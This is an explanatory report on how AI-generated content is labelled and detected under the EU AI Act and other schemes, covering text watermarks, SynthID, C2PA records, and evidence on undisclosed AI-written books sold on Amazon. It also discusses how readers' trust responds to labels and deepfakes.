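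### The dates and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That extension has expired, as Jarovsky (2026) noted on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to label content generated before August.

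A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June, sets out how companies can comply. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have since judged it adequate. The European Commission's list (2026) had 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of which had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and the music generators Suno and Udio weren't listed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

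The code usually requires two kinds of mark, because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that pictures and recordings need both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, since copying the words does not copy the metadata. Text of under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 150 English words, needs no watermark. Most sonnets are shorter than that, so a chatbot that follows the code can generate one without marking it.

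Readers may also find it hard to check longer works. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, reports that the code allows only specialists to use less reliable detection methods, including searches for watermarks in ordinary text. A prize jury that suspects a story was machine-written might therefore need a specialist. The restriction could protect authors from people who misread a weak result, but it also means that a watermark in a novel does little to inform its buyers.

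### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division looks random and changes from word to word. The program then makes the green words somewhat more likely, and the model picks a word as usual.

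Suppose that after "She opened the", a model gives "door" and "window" a 50% chance each, and only "door" is green. The program multiplies the weight of each green word by a fixed factor, say 2.7, which raises the chance of "door" to about 73%. Either word makes sense, so a reader has no reason to notice the change.

A checker with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green words, without needing the prompt or the model. Someone who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. If a text has N words and G of them are green, the checker calculates

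z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce on average. The bottom is that number's standard deviation. In a text of 200 words, chance would produce about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the checker finds 130, then

z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2

A person writing without the key would reach 130 or more only about once in 75,000 texts.

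This false-alarm rate comes from a probability calculation, whereas a detector's has to come from tests on samples of human writing. The calculated rate therefore shouldn't be higher for people writing in a second language or an unfamiliar genre. But the calculation assumes that each word is a separate trial, which isn't true of a poem with a refrain. If the refrain happens to contain several green pairs of words, every repetition adds them to the count again, so a careful checker counts each distinct pair only once.

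This kind of watermark also doesn't depend on style. Fine-tuning a model on one author's books removed nearly everything Pangram could recognise in its prose, but the green words would remain if the company running the model kept favouring them.

### Short and rewritten texts

Short texts give the checker too few words to rule out chance. The table assumes that 65% of the words are green, as in the example above.

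| Words in the text | Green words | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| 120 | 78 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |

A watermark score that would be persuasive for one suspected 120-word sonnet would be poor evidence in a contest with 3,000 entries, because about two unmarked poems would reach that score by chance.

Predictable text also carries a weaker mark. After "Once upon a", a model will nearly always continue with "time", and a modest boost to the green words won't change that. The mark is also weaker when someone asks a chatbot to copy out a story with the commas corrected, because the chatbot has few words to choose.

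Replacing one word disrupts the mark in two places, because the colour of each word depends on the word before it. If an author replaces half the words at random, about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs survive. Those pairs remain 65% green, while the rest return to 50%. The 200-word text would then have about 107 or 108 green words and a z of about 1.1. At that rate, the checker would need about 3,200 words to get back to 4.2.

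People who paraphrase usually keep some phrases intact, so a mark can survive their rewriting. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the checker needed an average of 800 tokens to detect the mark in text that people had heavily paraphrased, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A rewritten short story might be long enough to identify, but a rewritten poem probably wouldn't be.

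Marks can also be forged. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that someone could learn enough about such a scheme from a model's answers to imitate or remove its mark, for under $50 and with a success rate above 80%. A rival could in principle forge a chatbot's mark in a text and attribute that text to an innocent author. The rival would have to publish the forged text under the author's name, because adding a mark to a story the author has already published would change its wording.

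### Google's SynthID

SynthID, Google's watermarking system, marks text, pictures, audio and video. It marks a picture by changing its pixels slightly, in ways that people can't see but matching software can find. The changes are meant to survive ordinary cropping and compression.

In text, SynthID chooses each word through a tournament, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). The model draws several candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word may be drawn more than once. A secret key and the preceding words determine a random-looking score for each candidate in each round. Each round compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random, until one is left to become the next word. A checker with the key can later test whether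 a text's words score higher than chance would produce.

Because the candidates come from the model's own probabilities, the method can leave each word as likely as before when averaged over many possible keys. To test whether users noticed a difference, Google marked some of nearly 20 million answers from its chatbot Gemini. Users gave the marked and unmarked answers almost identical shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is good evidence that the mark doesn't spoil everyday answers, though presumably few of the rated answers were poems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, after Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its chatbot Claude, experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

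SynthID can find only its own marks, so finding none doesn't rule out a generator that uses another system. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says that Google has been working on this with other companies, including OpenAI, Apple and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, reports that Meta has a research demo that checks whether a picture came from Meta AI. Someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several tools. Under the code of practice, companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together, for example by sharing one checker.

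### Signed origin records

A watermark can show that a particular company's model generated something, but not what happened to it afterwards. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is designed to keep that history. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition in 2021, and its records are also known as Content Credentials. For a photograph, the process works like this:

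1. The camera takes the picture and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it covers.
2. It writes a list of statements, such as the time and the model of camera. An image generator would instead state that AI had made the picture.
3. It combines the statements with the hash and signs them with a private key. A certificate identifies whose key it is.
4. If the photographer edits the picture, compatible software adds a new signed record of the changes and a new hash, and keeps a link to the old record.
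5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether it should trust the certificates.

If every check succeeds, the viewer knows that the holder of the key signed these statements about this file and that nobody has changed the protected data since. This is much stronger evidence than a visible signature, like the cartoonist's name that ChatGPT copied onto a fake New Yorker cartoon. But the checks can't show that the statements are true. Someone could point a signing camera at a generated picture on a screen and get a genuine record of having taken a photograph.

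The equipment can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user found a way to make its multiple-exposure feature sign a picture the camera hadn't taken. This showed that the scheme depends on manufacturers, but also that they can withdraw trust from a faulty device.

An accurate record can still lead to a misleading label. In 2024, Meta began labelling pictures "Made with AI", partly based on metadata from editing programs. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after small repairs, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The metadata showed that an AI tool had been used, but the original label implied that AI had made the whole picture.

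The record can easily be lost without anyone intending to deceive. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites remove metadata when people upload pictures. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and they had to open the description to see it. A company can store a copy of the record online and use a watermark to find it, which is one reason to combine the two methods.

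A signed record can stay with an e-book file, but it is lost when someone retypes a poem or pastes it into an email. It also cannot show whether a person composed the words they typed into a word processor. It could prove that a draft existed on a certain date if a trusted service had signed the time. That would have helped an author like Orélien, who said he had drafted his disputed novel in 2019.

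### China, Deezer and the Authors Guild

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and go further than Article 50. They require a visible label on many kinds of generated content, including text from AI writing services, and they require hidden information in the file's metadata. They also have no lighter rule for art, so a chatbot's story would normally need a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle.

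Platforms in China have to check what users post. If the metadata identifies a work as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is. If only the user has declared it, the notice should say that the work may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it can label the work as suspected AI content. Viewers can see from these labels how strong the evidence is, which they couldn't from a plain "AI" badge. The hardest cases, with no metadata or declaration, still rely on detection.

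Users can ask a provider for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. This record could settle a dispute that the text alone can't, because it connects a user to something the model generated. But the provider also has to keep information about people's private writing. European providers don't have to keep such records, and under the Commission's guidelines they should not process information about a work's creator to mark it.

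In June 2025 the French music service Deezer began tagging albums that contain AI-generated tracks, without relying on uploaders to disclose them. It also keeps fully generated songs out of its recommendations. Detection is easier with audio than it would be with text. Afchar and colleagues at Deezer explained in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) that a step many generators use to build up sound leaves small, regularly spaced peaks in its frequencies. These peaks come from the generator's design, whatever the song. A simple test for them was more than 99% accurate in several trials.

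This method can fail when a recording has been altered or comes from a new kind of generator. In an earlier paper, Afchar and colleagues warned that both problems could defeat a classifier with 99.8% accuracy in the laboratory. The method can also produce false alarms. If a service checked 100,000 human-made tracks a day and wrongly tagged one in a thousand as machine-made, it would mislabel 100 tracks daily, and the musicians would need a way to appeal.

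The Authors Guild labels human work instead. Its "Human Authored" certificate, introduced in January 2025, lets American authors put a logo on a book if a person wrote the text, though they may have used AI for minor purposes such as checking spelling. The author registers the book, declares that it qualifies and signs an agreement to use the logo. Readers can look the book up in a public database.

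The certificate relies on the author's word, so its value as evidence depends on how many people would lie to get it. Lying carries a risk, because the Guild owns the logo as a trademark and an author who misuses it breaks an agreement as well as misleading readers. The declarations that the Caine Prize now requires work in a similar way. But an author willing to put their name on a generated novel may also be willing to misuse the logo.

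| Scheme | What it relies on | Treatment of a machine-made novel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50 | Providers' hidden marks and deployers' disclosures | Hidden mark, but normally no visible label | Rewriting and unmarked models |
| China's rules | Metadata, users' declarations and platforms' checks | Normally a visible label | Removed metadata and false silence |
| Deezer | Traces in the sound | None, since it covers only music | Altered audio and new generators |
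| Human Authored | The author's declaration | No certificate | False declarations |

### What a missing mark means

A valid mark is strong evidence that a machine took part in making a work, because human works rarely acquire one by accident. Machine-made works can lack a mark for many ordinary reasons, so a missing mark is usually weak evidence that no machine was involved. The work may be too short, too heavily rewritten, or older than the companies' use of marks. The user may also have run a freely downloadable model on their own computer and switched the watermark off. Someone who wants to deceive readers can choose whichever way of avoiding a mark is easiest.

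The size of the difference depends on how many machine-made works still have a mark that the checker can find. If b is again the base rate, m is the share of machine-made works with a detectable mark, and human works never have one, then

P(machine-made, given no mark) = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)]

Suppose half the stories in a pile are machine-made and 40% of those still have a mark. Any story with a mark is machine-made, but one without a mark has a 37.5% chance of being machine-made, only modestly below the original 50%.

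| Machine-made stories with a detectable mark | Chance that an unmarked story is machine-made |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

A missing mark would be useful evidence that a person made the work if nearly all generators marked their output and few marks got lost. Article 50 may make missing marks more informative in the EU for images and long texts straight from a chatbot. It can't for the stories that matter most in a dispute, because a writer who wants to pass off generated work has a strong reason to remove the mark.

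A valid watermark shows that a chatbot chose much of the wording, but not who wrote the draft it may have been reworking. If a person writes out a chatbot's plot in their own words, no watermark will show where the plot came from.

### Whether labels make unlabelled work seem genuine

People may read too much into a missing label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. One group saw no warnings, while another saw warnings on only some of the false headlines.

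| Headlines | Share of false headlines people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No warnings on any headline | 29.8% |
| False headlines with a warning | 16.1% |
| False headlines without a warning, where others had one | 36.2% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that carried them, but made people more willing to share false headlines without one. Readers apparently assumed that a headline with no warning had been checked and found accurate. That assumption is unreliable because fact-checkers can't examine every headline, just as a watermark checker can't find every machine-made story.

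Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels for AI pictures in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe (*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, 2025). People found false claims less credible when the generated picture beside them was labeled. But where labels were in use, people found false claims more credible when they came with a human-made picture, which had no label. The labels also made people doubt true claims that came with a generated picture. Both errors come from treating a label about who made a picture as a sign of whether its message is true.

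Neither experiment used fiction or poetry, and readers of a novel aren't checking whether its events happened. The risk with books is more direct, because readers want to know whether a machine wrote the book, and that is what the label is about. European readers who see AI labels on videos and news articles may suppose that an unlabelled novel has a human author, though the law never required a label on it. Researchers could easily test how often readers make this mistake by labelling only some of the machine-made stories in a set and asking readers who wrote the rest.

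Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect for headlines by also marking many of the true ones as true. People would then consider sharing 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly less than when there were no warnings. An unlabelled headline now seemed unchecked instead of approved. "Human Authored" certificates could do something similar for books if many authors used them alongside labels on machine-made work. This would disadvantage human authors who don't join, because readers might wonder why their books have no logo.

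## Undisclosed AI text on Amazon and what it does to trust

Someone who buys a novel on Amazon usually sees no label, watermark or certificate showing whether AI wrote it. Amazon asks self-publishing authors whether AI generated their books but doesn't tell buyers the answer. A lot of machine-written text has reached readers this way since 2023, and researchers have begun to measure how much of it people buy.

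### What Amazon asks authors and shows buyers

Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require anyone who uses Kindle Direct Publishing, the company's self-publishing service, to declare text, images or translations that an AI tool created, however heavily they edited the result. A novelist who rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's draft must still declare it. Authors needn't declare work that they created themselves and then improved with AI, or work that they wrote themselves after brainstorming with a chatbot, even if the chatbot came up with the plot.

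Amazon doesn't pass the declaration on to customers, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026). Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the current page with 94 archived copies and found that the rule's wording has been the same since September 2023.

Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon also cut its upload limit that month to three new titles a day per user, which still allows more than a thousand a year. Entangled Text describes a stricter limit of two titles per format each week, introduced in 2026, but in September of that year *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) still gave the limit as three a day.

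Some authors don't want readers to know they used AI. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and advised other authors not to disclose their use of it. An author could keep this from readers and still obey Amazon's rule, which requires only a private declaration to Amazon.

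### Sales of 14,419 self-published novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. Three of the four researchers also ran the experiment in which MFA writers competed with fine-tuned models. The team excluded titles with almost no sales, drew a random sample across genres and release dates, and obtained each book's full text. About 60% of the sample was romance. One of the five largest publishers, which has its own interest in the question, supplied daily Amazon sales up to June 2026.

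The table covers each book's launch period, which runs from its first advance orders to 90 days after release.

| AI text detected in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| More than 50% (included in the row above) | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

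On average, a book with more than 25% AI text sold a little over half as many copies at launch as a book with none. But such books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Most sold few copies, while the most successful one sold 80,431 in a year, earning $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

The growth came from many authors. Of the 385 who released more books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 published more per month than before. Many others tried AI once and didn't publish faster.

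Chakrabarty and colleagues write that none of the 14,419 books disclosed whether they contained AI text, though their main text doesn't explain how they checked. This can only refer to disclosure that readers could see, since some of the books' writers may have told Amazon whether they used AI.

### What the figures owe to the detector

Every share in the table depends on Pangram 3.3, which labelled each chapter window by window. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted a window as AI text if Pangram gave it any label other than human, even light assistance. A novel can therefore score above 25% without a machine having written a quarter of it. If an author had a chatbot polish an entire manuscript, the novel could score far higher, and Amazon wouldn't require the author to declare anything.

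The counting method also makes the middle band unreliable. A novel counts as having no AI text only if every window passes. Suppose a novel has 200 windows and Pangram wrongly flags one human window in a thousand. If the errors are independent, about 18% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged window, which is about the size of the whole "up to 25%" band. The real error rate for windows of romance or fantasy could be lower, but even a small rate adds up over 200 windows.

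Random errors of this kind would almost never push a human-written novel above 25%, so the 20% figure is much more reliable. It could still be too high if some authors' styles trigger false positives throughout a book, or too low if other authors used fine-tuned models that the detector rarely catches.

Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 Amazon e-books of every kind, including 9,923 from 2020 to 2022. It flagged almost none of these older books as AI-written, so it wasn't mistaking ordinary self-published prose from those years for a machine's. The share it flagged rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

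Their other check doesn't use a detector. Monthly releases grew from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all the growth, its share of releases should be

(300,000 − 100,000) / 300,000 ≈ 67%

which is close to what Pangram found. The calculation assumes that people would otherwise have gone on publishing at the 2022 rate, but a badly wrong detector would be unlikely to agree with it year after year.

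Reimers and Waldfogel's share is much higher than 20% mainly because they included titles that hardly anyone buys, and categories such as travel and computing, where AI text is most common. Romance and general fiction had some of the lowest shares.

### Whether machine text took sales from human authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI text has diluted the market, meaning that the number of books has grown faster than the money readers spend on them. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles with sales in their sample grew 19.2-fold but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by about half.

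Much of that fall may have nothing to do with AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so all of them were new in the first quarter, but many were two or three years old by 2026. If these books sold best soon after release, as most do, revenue per title would have fallen even if nobody had used AI.

The launch-period figures are better evidence because they avoid this problem by comparing books at the same age. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average launch revenue for books with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres. Poorly selling AI books can't explain that fall, since the average excludes books with detected AI text. But launch revenue rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, when AI text was already spreading fast, so the timing doesn't fit the idea that AI text steadily reduced revenue.

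The researchers also found that human authors held fewer of the top places in genres and months with more AI text. Among the sampled titles, books without any AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where such text was rarest and about 63% where it was most common. Some of this difference is expected, because machine-made books will take more of the top places as they make up more of the catalogue, even if every human-written book sells as many copies as before.

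Fantasy and horror were the exception to the fall in launch revenue. AI text arrived latest in those genres, and revenue for books without it rose by 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that the decline elsewhere wasn't a general slump. They may be right, but a boom in fantasy for any other reason would produce the same pattern. They rightly describe all these comparisons as associational. Stronger evidence would come from a change that reached some genres before others, for example if Amazon tried an upload limit on romance first.

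Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had driven out established writers. Those who were publishing before 2023 released more books afterwards. According to the latest revision of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), these writers published about as many books without AI text as before, so books with AI text must account for the increase. The two teams' results are compatible, because a novelist can keep writing while earning less from each book.

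Reimers and Waldfogel also estimate that AI books increased the value readers got from 2025's new books, beyond the prices they paid, by about 7%. In the revision, they say only that the gain was modest. They infer a book's value from how many people seem to have bought it. If a reader who would have refused a machine-made novel buys one without knowing, the purchase still counts as a benefit.

### "AI-generated" as a complaint and as a charge

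Some Amazon customers suspect that AI wrote the books they buy. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and used GPT-5.2 to score how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), though two of them didn't mention AI at all. The sample favoured one-star reviews and those that other customers had found helpful, so 4.4% is the rate among the most visible critical reviews, not the share of buyers who suspect AI.

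Reviewers often use "AI-generated" to mean shallow, generic or badly written. Of the 36 genuine allegations, seven came without a reason, and 19 rested mainly on the style, the thin content or the quality of the writing. Two reviewers alleged that books from 2018 and 2019 were AI-generated, though no chatbot could have written them then. Some reviewers also took poor grammar as a sign of AI, the opposite of what Russell and colleagues' expert readers had learned.

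Other reviewers made a factual charge and gave evidence for it. One wrote that a herbal guide's author didn't exist and its photographs showed the wrong plants. Others pointed to chatbot responses left in the text or generated pictures. Seven of the 36 allegations rested mainly on a missing author or visible AI output. A missing author doesn't prove that a book was machine-written, since some writers use pen names, but an invented herbalist with invented qualifications would be hard to explain innocently.

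Dibia gives more weight to an allegation of AI use when several reviewers make it about the same book. Eight books drew at least two allegations, and reviewers of four of those also cited concrete evidence. Agreement alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because customers can read earlier reviews before writing their own.

How often reviewers blame AI also varies with the book's subject. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also blamed AI when the book was in a category about AI, compared with 4.4% in gardening, history and self-help. Books about AI may be machine-written more often, or their subject may make readers more likely to suspect AI.

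These allegations had no visible effect on the bestseller lists. The median rank was 5.5 for accused books and 7 for the others. But the sample included only bestsellers, so it left out any books that suspicion had kept off the lists. None of the eight categories was fiction, so the result may not hold for romance readers.

### A market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) sets out economists' standard account of what happens when sellers know something about their goods that buyers can't see. Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars, and a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

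Suppose that owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, with all values equally common, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw them, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only about $563 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

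For novels, let h be the share that people wrote. If a reader would pay $6 for a human novel and $2 for a machine-made one, then the most that reader would pay for a novel of unknown origin is

6h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 4h

dollars. If four in five novels are human, this is $5.20. Suppose novelists need $4.50 a copy to make the next book worth writing. They will stop once fewer than 62.5% of novels are human, which lowers the human share and the price further, until only machine-made novels are left at $2.

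The story depends on several assumptions. The first holds on Amazon, where authors know how they wrote their books and buyers mostly don't.

It is less clear that buyers would pay so much more for a human book. Readers rate the same story lower when they think a machine wrote it, but Abel and Johnson's readers offered almost as much money and time for the ending of a story by ChatGPT. In the critical reviews, too, people who alleged AI use complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation, which suggests that many were angry about quality and blamed AI for it.

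Readers of genre fiction may also care less about a distinctive author than readers of literary fiction do. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of phrases of five or more words that appear in only a handful of earlier books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. By this measure, the top-earning books in their sample with no AI text were much closer to those with substantial AI text than to prize-level literary work. The average was 37.2% for the 200 top earners with no AI text, 41.6% for the 200 with substantial AI text, and 19.1% for 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes.

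Akerlof's buyers also know nothing about a particar car except the average quality of those on sale, whereas book buyers can read a sample, check the ratings or choose an author they already like. AI books sold less than human ones even without labels, so buyers were responding to something they could see, if only the authors' lack of a following. Reimers and Waldfogel found that most of the gap in popularity arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When they compared books the same author had published with and without AI, the gap was less than half as large.

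Books of unknown origin also don't sell at a single price. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, the average price was $7.93 for books with AI text and $16.53 for the rest. Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay Amazon a monthly fee and nothing extra for each book, so they lose time on a disappointing novel but no additional money.

Finally, the account predicts that human authors will leave, but so far they haven't. The number of human-written books on Amazon and their popularity have stayed about the same since 2022. That could change if earnings keep falling, because writers may finish the books they've already started before giving up.

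The evidence therefore fits crowding better than a market for lemons. Crowding would occur even if every buyer knew how each book was made, because more books would still compete for readers' time and for places in Amazon's rankings. Labels would solve a lemons problem, but they would reduce crowding only if many readers avoided the labelled books. Amazon could test this by showing its AI declarations to a random half of customers and comparing what the two halves bought.

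Akerlof described remedies that don't need a law, including guarantees and brand names. A "Human Authored" certificate is a guarantee of origin, and a familiar name on the cover is a brand. But readers can only infer from a brand that the next book will resemble the last, and they can infer that as reliably from a pen name used for forty machine-made romances as from a real person's name.

### Distrust in a mixed market

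A lemons market lowers buyers' opinion of everything on sale. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch and colleagues found a more selective distrust when they asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their written profiles. Participants who believed that people had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that AI had written them all. But participants who believed the set was mixed put less trust in hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

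The result suggests that people don't object to machine text when everybody uses it. When only some people use AI, it may look like a choice, and others may infer, for example, that the person made little effort or has something to hide. Amazon sells books written with and without AI, and buyers have to guess which are which.

Their guesses will often be wrong, which harms human authors. Dibia thinks people who write about AI are especially vulnerable, because their subject makes readers suspect them of using it and they can't refute the accusation on the book's page. Accurate labels would direct the distrust at AI-written books but wouldn't remove it, since readers would still be choosing from a mix of human and AI work. But the experiment measured trust in strangers offering a place to sleep, which is very different from enjoying a thriller, so the effect on novels could be much smaller.

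### Recordings as a check on what people say

A reader of the herbal guide with the wrong photographs could be poisoned. Readers have to trust factual works in a way they rarely have to trust novels. Philosophers discussing how AI threatens this kind of trust have mostly written about recordings.

Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support our trust in what people tell us in two ways. They can settle disputes. If a minister denies having made a promise, a video can show otherwise. They also encourage honesty even when nobody checks them, because people are more careful to tell the truth when they know a recording may exist. Rini fears that convincing fakes will weaken both functions, damaging trust in ordinary testimony as well as in videos.

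Don Fallis explains the loss in terms of probability in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021). He argues that a video carries less information about an event the more likely it is that such a video would exist if the event had never happened. As with a detector's flag, the strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely the video is to exist if the event happened than if it didn't.

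Before seeing a video of a mayor taking a bribe, you might put the chance of such a bribe at 1%. If the video is 1,000 times more likely to exist when the bribe happened than when it didn't, seeing it raises that chance to about 91%. If fakes become so common that the ratio falls to 20, seeing it raises the chance to only about 17%. Viewers who then refuse to believe a genuine video are reasoning correctly, but they fail to learn that the mayor took a bribe.

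Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that trust in recordings has always depended on more than how hard they were to fake. People have doctored photographs since the nineteenth century, but viewers could still rely on pictures because photographers, newspapers and archives followed norms for making and presenting them, and risked their reputations if they didn't. He thinks the remedy is to maintain those norms and institutions, and that researchers have put too much hope in technical fixes.

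This fits Fallis's ratio well. If an event is invented, a newspaper that has spoken to witnesses and examined the original file is much less likely to publish a video of it than an anonymous account is. Signed records of origin can help, but viewers still have to trust whoever signed them. Habgood-Coote's reply is weaker for a bystander's phone video of a police beating. Such videos were persuasive because nobody had to vouch for the person filming. If people now believe them only after a newspaper approves them, bystanders have lost some of the power that Rini wants to protect.

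### Calling true evidence fake

Once people know that fake recordings exist, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2019.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched video of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. Among participants who had read about the scandal, the dismissal raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. It largely failed among those who had seen video, so recordings still acted as the check that Rini describes. But the experiments took place before realistic video generators were in wide use, and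 the excuse might now work against video too.

Warnings can do similar harm. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. In signal detection terms, the warnings changed response bias but not sensitivity. Participants got no better at spotting fakes, but became more likely to call a video fake even when it was real. Reviewers who called books from 2018 and 2019 "AI-generated" seem to have made the same mistake.

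### What a novel asks readers to believe

Little of this applies to the events in a novel. If a character takes a bribe, no reader concludes that a real official did, and the plot is the same whether a person or a chatbot invented the scene. A historical novel may mislead readers about the past, but they can check its facts elsewhere, whoever wrote it.

Readers of a novel can be deceived about its author. In the early 2000s readers admired the fiction of JT LeRoy, supposedly a young man who had survived prostitution and homelessness. LeRoy turned out to be an invention of the writer Laura Albert, and in 2007 a jury found that she had committed fraud by signing a film contract in his name. The novels hadn't changed, but many people had read them as testimony from someone who had lived through something similar. A chatbot's novel published under the name of an invented survivor would deceive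 readers in the same way.

It may matter very little, though, to a romance reader who never assumed the name on the cover belonged to a real person.

False claims about authorship are also harder to expose than false claims about events. Inspectors could examine the railway bridge in Lancaster, but a novelist usually works alone, and nobody else has a right to see the drafts and letters.
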